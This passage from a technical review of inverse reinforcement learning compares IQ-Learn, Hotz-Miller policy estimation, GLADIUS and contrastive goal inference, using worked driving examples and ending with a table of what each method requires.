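Whatever $Q$ we choose, it is the solution of the planning problem for $r_Q$. So we can search over $Q$ and never solve one. In the game between reward and policy, the policy player's best response to $r_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$, which we can write down at once. Substituting it leaves one player and one maximisation:

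$$\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V_Q(s_0)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\psi\big(r_Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The last term penalises large rewards, for example with $\psi(x)=x^2/4$.

Kang shows that the first two terms are the log-probability of the expert's actions under the softmax of $Q$, so without the penalty, IQ-Learn is behavioural cloning with a particular kind of network. We can add any function of the state to $Q$ without changing the fit, and each such addition changes the reward by a shaping term.

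The penalty therefore determines which reward is recovered. Among the Q-values that reproduce the 60-20-20 split on the three-route map, those with the smallest squared penalty give a reward of 0.27 for the direct road and −0.41 for the turning and for each side street. The direct route's total reward is still 1.10 higher than that of either other route, so the predictions are right, but the trips give no evidence that the driver dislikes turning. Kang calls this a preference of the penalty, not identification of the true reward.

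The network's $Q$-values also combine the reward with the environment's transition probabilities. In the exit example, the softmax of $Q$ makes the same wrong prediction after the swap as the log-policy reward. To adapt, we have to recover $r_Q$ using the original transition probabilities and then plan again with the new ones. The result depends on which shaping the penalty favoured.

IQ-Learn's reward formula contains an exact average over next states, so the reward satisfies the Bellman equation by construction, as Kang says. Zeng and colleagues call the reward a poor estimate because nothing guarantees that it satisfies the equation. Their criticism has some merit in practice, where the average usually has to be estimated from samples.

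The log-sum-exp is easy to compute for a handful of actions but not for continuous ones, such as a robot's motor commands. For continuous actions, IQ-Learn trains a separate policy to approximate the log-sum-exp, which brings back part of the inner loop. In the one-demonstration benchmark, IQ-Learn was much faster per iteration than ML-IRL and nearly matched the expert on Hopper, but it reached only a third of the expert's score on Humanoid.

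### Estimating the expert's policy first

In 1993, long before IQ-Learn, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed a way to avoid the inner loop. Their method estimates the expert's policy from the recorded choices, then uses that estimate to compute the future value of each choice.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show how this relates to MaxEnt IRL. Both fit a softmax of

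$$Q_w(s,a)=r_w(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_w(s',a')-\log\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where the next action $a'$ comes from some policy $\tilde\pi$. In MaxEnt IRL and Rust's algorithm, $\tilde\pi$ is the soft-Q policy for the current reward, so it changes at every update. Hotz and Miller use the estimated expert policy, which stays fixed. With a linear reward, the expected future features and entropy are then the same for every $w$. We can compute them once, and finding $w$ becomes an ordinary logistic regression.

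For the driver, suppose the four side-street trips split evenly. The future entropy after the turning is $\log2$, so the turning has value $\log2$, while the direct road has value $\theta$. To match the 60 per cent share, we need $\theta=\log1.5+\log2=\log3$. This is the same answer as before, found without planning.

The weakness is the first step, which estimates the policy from choice frequencies. If the four trips had instead split three to one, the estimated entropy at the fork would fall to 0.56 and the estimate of $\theta$ to 0.97. Maximum likelihood would still give 1.10, because it uses the fact that both side streets have reward 0 and so must be equally popular. Small samples tend to look less random than the policy that produced them, so the error doesn't simply average out. In a state with no recorded choices, the frequencies give no policy.

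Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira's 2002 remedy is to fit the reward again, using the fitted policy as the new $\tilde\pi$. In the example, the first fit predicts an even split at the fork, so the second gives 1.10. Sanghvi and colleagues note that repeating this step converges to Rust's solution if the first estimate is close enough.

Hotz and Miller's method still needs the transition probabilities to compute what happens in the future. An estimated transition model adds errors that build up over a simulated trajectory, and Kang warns that such models need vast amounts of data when the state has many dimensions. In 2019 Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt replaced the model with recorded transitions. One of their methods assumes an anchor action with reward 0 and solves the anchor equation for the soft values by repeated regression. In each round, we take the recorded transitions where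 the expert chose the anchor and predict

$$-\log\hat\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma V_{\text{previous}}(s')$$

from the state $s$. For the engine manager, this starts at 2.30 for a new engine and approaches 23.03, and it takes 44 rounds to get within 1 per cent.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a general method from the same two steps. A classifier estimates the expert's policy, and regressions compute the values. Both are standard supervised learning, so one can use any model that suits the data.

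The regressions need care because each relies on the result of the previous one. Kang gives an example in which a related method, which updates a linear value estimate after each transition, can diverge. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and every reward is zero. The estimated values are $v$ and $2v$, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the correct answer is $v=0$. But an update from state 1 moves $v$ towards $0.99\times2v$, which is further from zero. If 99 per cent of the data come from state 1, any error in $v$ grows exponentially. Running each regression to completion avoids some of this instability, though the estimates may still settle on the wrong values if the model can't represent the right ones.

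### GLADIUS and the return of a small game

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) introduced GLADIUS, which combines the two steps into one loss and learns from fixed records of states, actions and next states. Kang helped develop GLADIUS, so his assessments of competing methods may not be impartial.

As in IQ-Learn, the unknown is $Q$. One part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The other part is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, which determines the overall level of the Q-values in each state. IQ-Learn relies on its penalty to set this level. The anchor action's reward is the only one in the loss, so no reward has to be guessed.

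Each record contains only one next state, but the Bellman equation uses the average value over all possible next states. Suppose the anchor has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 2, and $\gamma=0.9$. The correct Q-value is 0.9, but it gives an error of 0.9 or −0.9 in any single record, so the squared error is always 0.81. The optimiser could reduce this error by wrongly assigning the two next states equal values.

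The excess is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. GLADIUS estimates it with a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, trained to predict the average of $V_Q(s')$, and subtracts it:

$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\;\mathbb E\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\Big(\big(r_A(s)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$, $r_A(s)$ is the known reward of the anchor $a_s$, and $\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}$ is 1 when the expert took the anchor and 0 otherwise. In the example, the best $\zeta$ is 1, the correction is 0.81, and the corrected error is zero.

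This is again a max-min problem, but a much easier one, because the second player only solves a regression with one correct answer for each $Q$ and doesn't need to run a policy. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and GLADIUS needs no second player to learn $Q$. After training, $\zeta$ also provides the average that IQ-Learn lacked, so the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$ for every action the data cover.

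Kang gives conditions under which the alternating updates reach the global optimum, although the loss is not convex. One condition is that the networks can adjust their outputs at each data point separately, which very wide networks can do if training changes them only slightly. The estimation error in $Q$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records. The method assumes a finite set of actions and, above all, a correct anchor.

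### Choosing from a list of goals

We can also avoid repeated planning by considering fewer possible reward functions. If the expert is trying to reach one of a known set of goals, we can do the heavy computation for all the goals in advance and reuse it for each new demonstration. Wantlin and colleagues took this approach, called amortised inference, in their 2026 work on contrastive goal inference.

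Picking the goal that the demonstration seems most likely to reach leaves out the partition function. Suppose a driver leaves A and goes 2 km east, and the possible destinations are 1 km west and 10 km east of A. The reward is −1 per kilometre, and there is only one sensible way to each place, so the soft value is roughly minus the remaining distance. After the first 2 km, the driver has 3 km left to the western destination or 8 km to the eastern one. The totals for the whole trip are −5 and −10, so the western destination seems far more likely, although the driver is heading away from it.

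The mistake is to compare trips of different lengths without the partition function, which favors the nearest goal whatever the driver does. The formula for guessing a taxi's destination corrects this by subtracting each goal's soft value at A, which is the log of its partition function. That value is −1 for the western destination and −10 for the eastern one, so the results are −4 for the western and 0 for the eastern. If both destinations were equally common to begin with, the eastern one is now about 55 times as likely as the western one.

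Contrastive learning can include this correction without computing it separately. Train a classifier to distinguish trajectories paired with their real goals from trajectories paired with goals chosen at random. For complete trajectories, the log-odds of the best possible classifier are

$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid g)}{p(\tau)}=R_g(\tau)-\log Z_g+\text{terms that are the same for every goal}.$$

The score for each goal already includes its partition function $Z_g$. Training the classifier requires many trajectories with known goals, and producing them may require a simulator and a lot of planning. After that, inferring a goal takes one pass through the network. But the classifier can only choose goals from its list, so it assigns a destination even to a driver who is out for a scenic drive or avoiding a particular street.

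### What each method needs

In this table, a simulator is any way of trying out new policies, including a real robot.

| Method | Simulator | Transition probabilities | Anchor action | Explicit reward | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested MaxEnt IRL | No | Yes | No | Yes | Full planning for each reward update |
| ML-IRL | Yes | No | No | Yes | One policy step in theory, several in practice |
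| PIRO | Yes | No | No | Yes | Several policy steps |
| TRIRL | Yes | No | No | Yes | One trust-region update |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | Only to extract the reward | No | No, implied by Q | None if actions are few and discrete |
| Hotz and Miller | No | Yes | Yes, unless features restrict the reward | Yes | None |
| Adusumilli and Eckardt's regressions | No | No | Yes | Computed afterwards | Repeated regressions |
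| GLADIUS | No | No | Yes | Computed from Q and ζ | One regression, updated alongside Q |
| Contrastive goal inference | For training, unless labelled trajectories exist | No | No | A goal from a list | None for a new demonstration |
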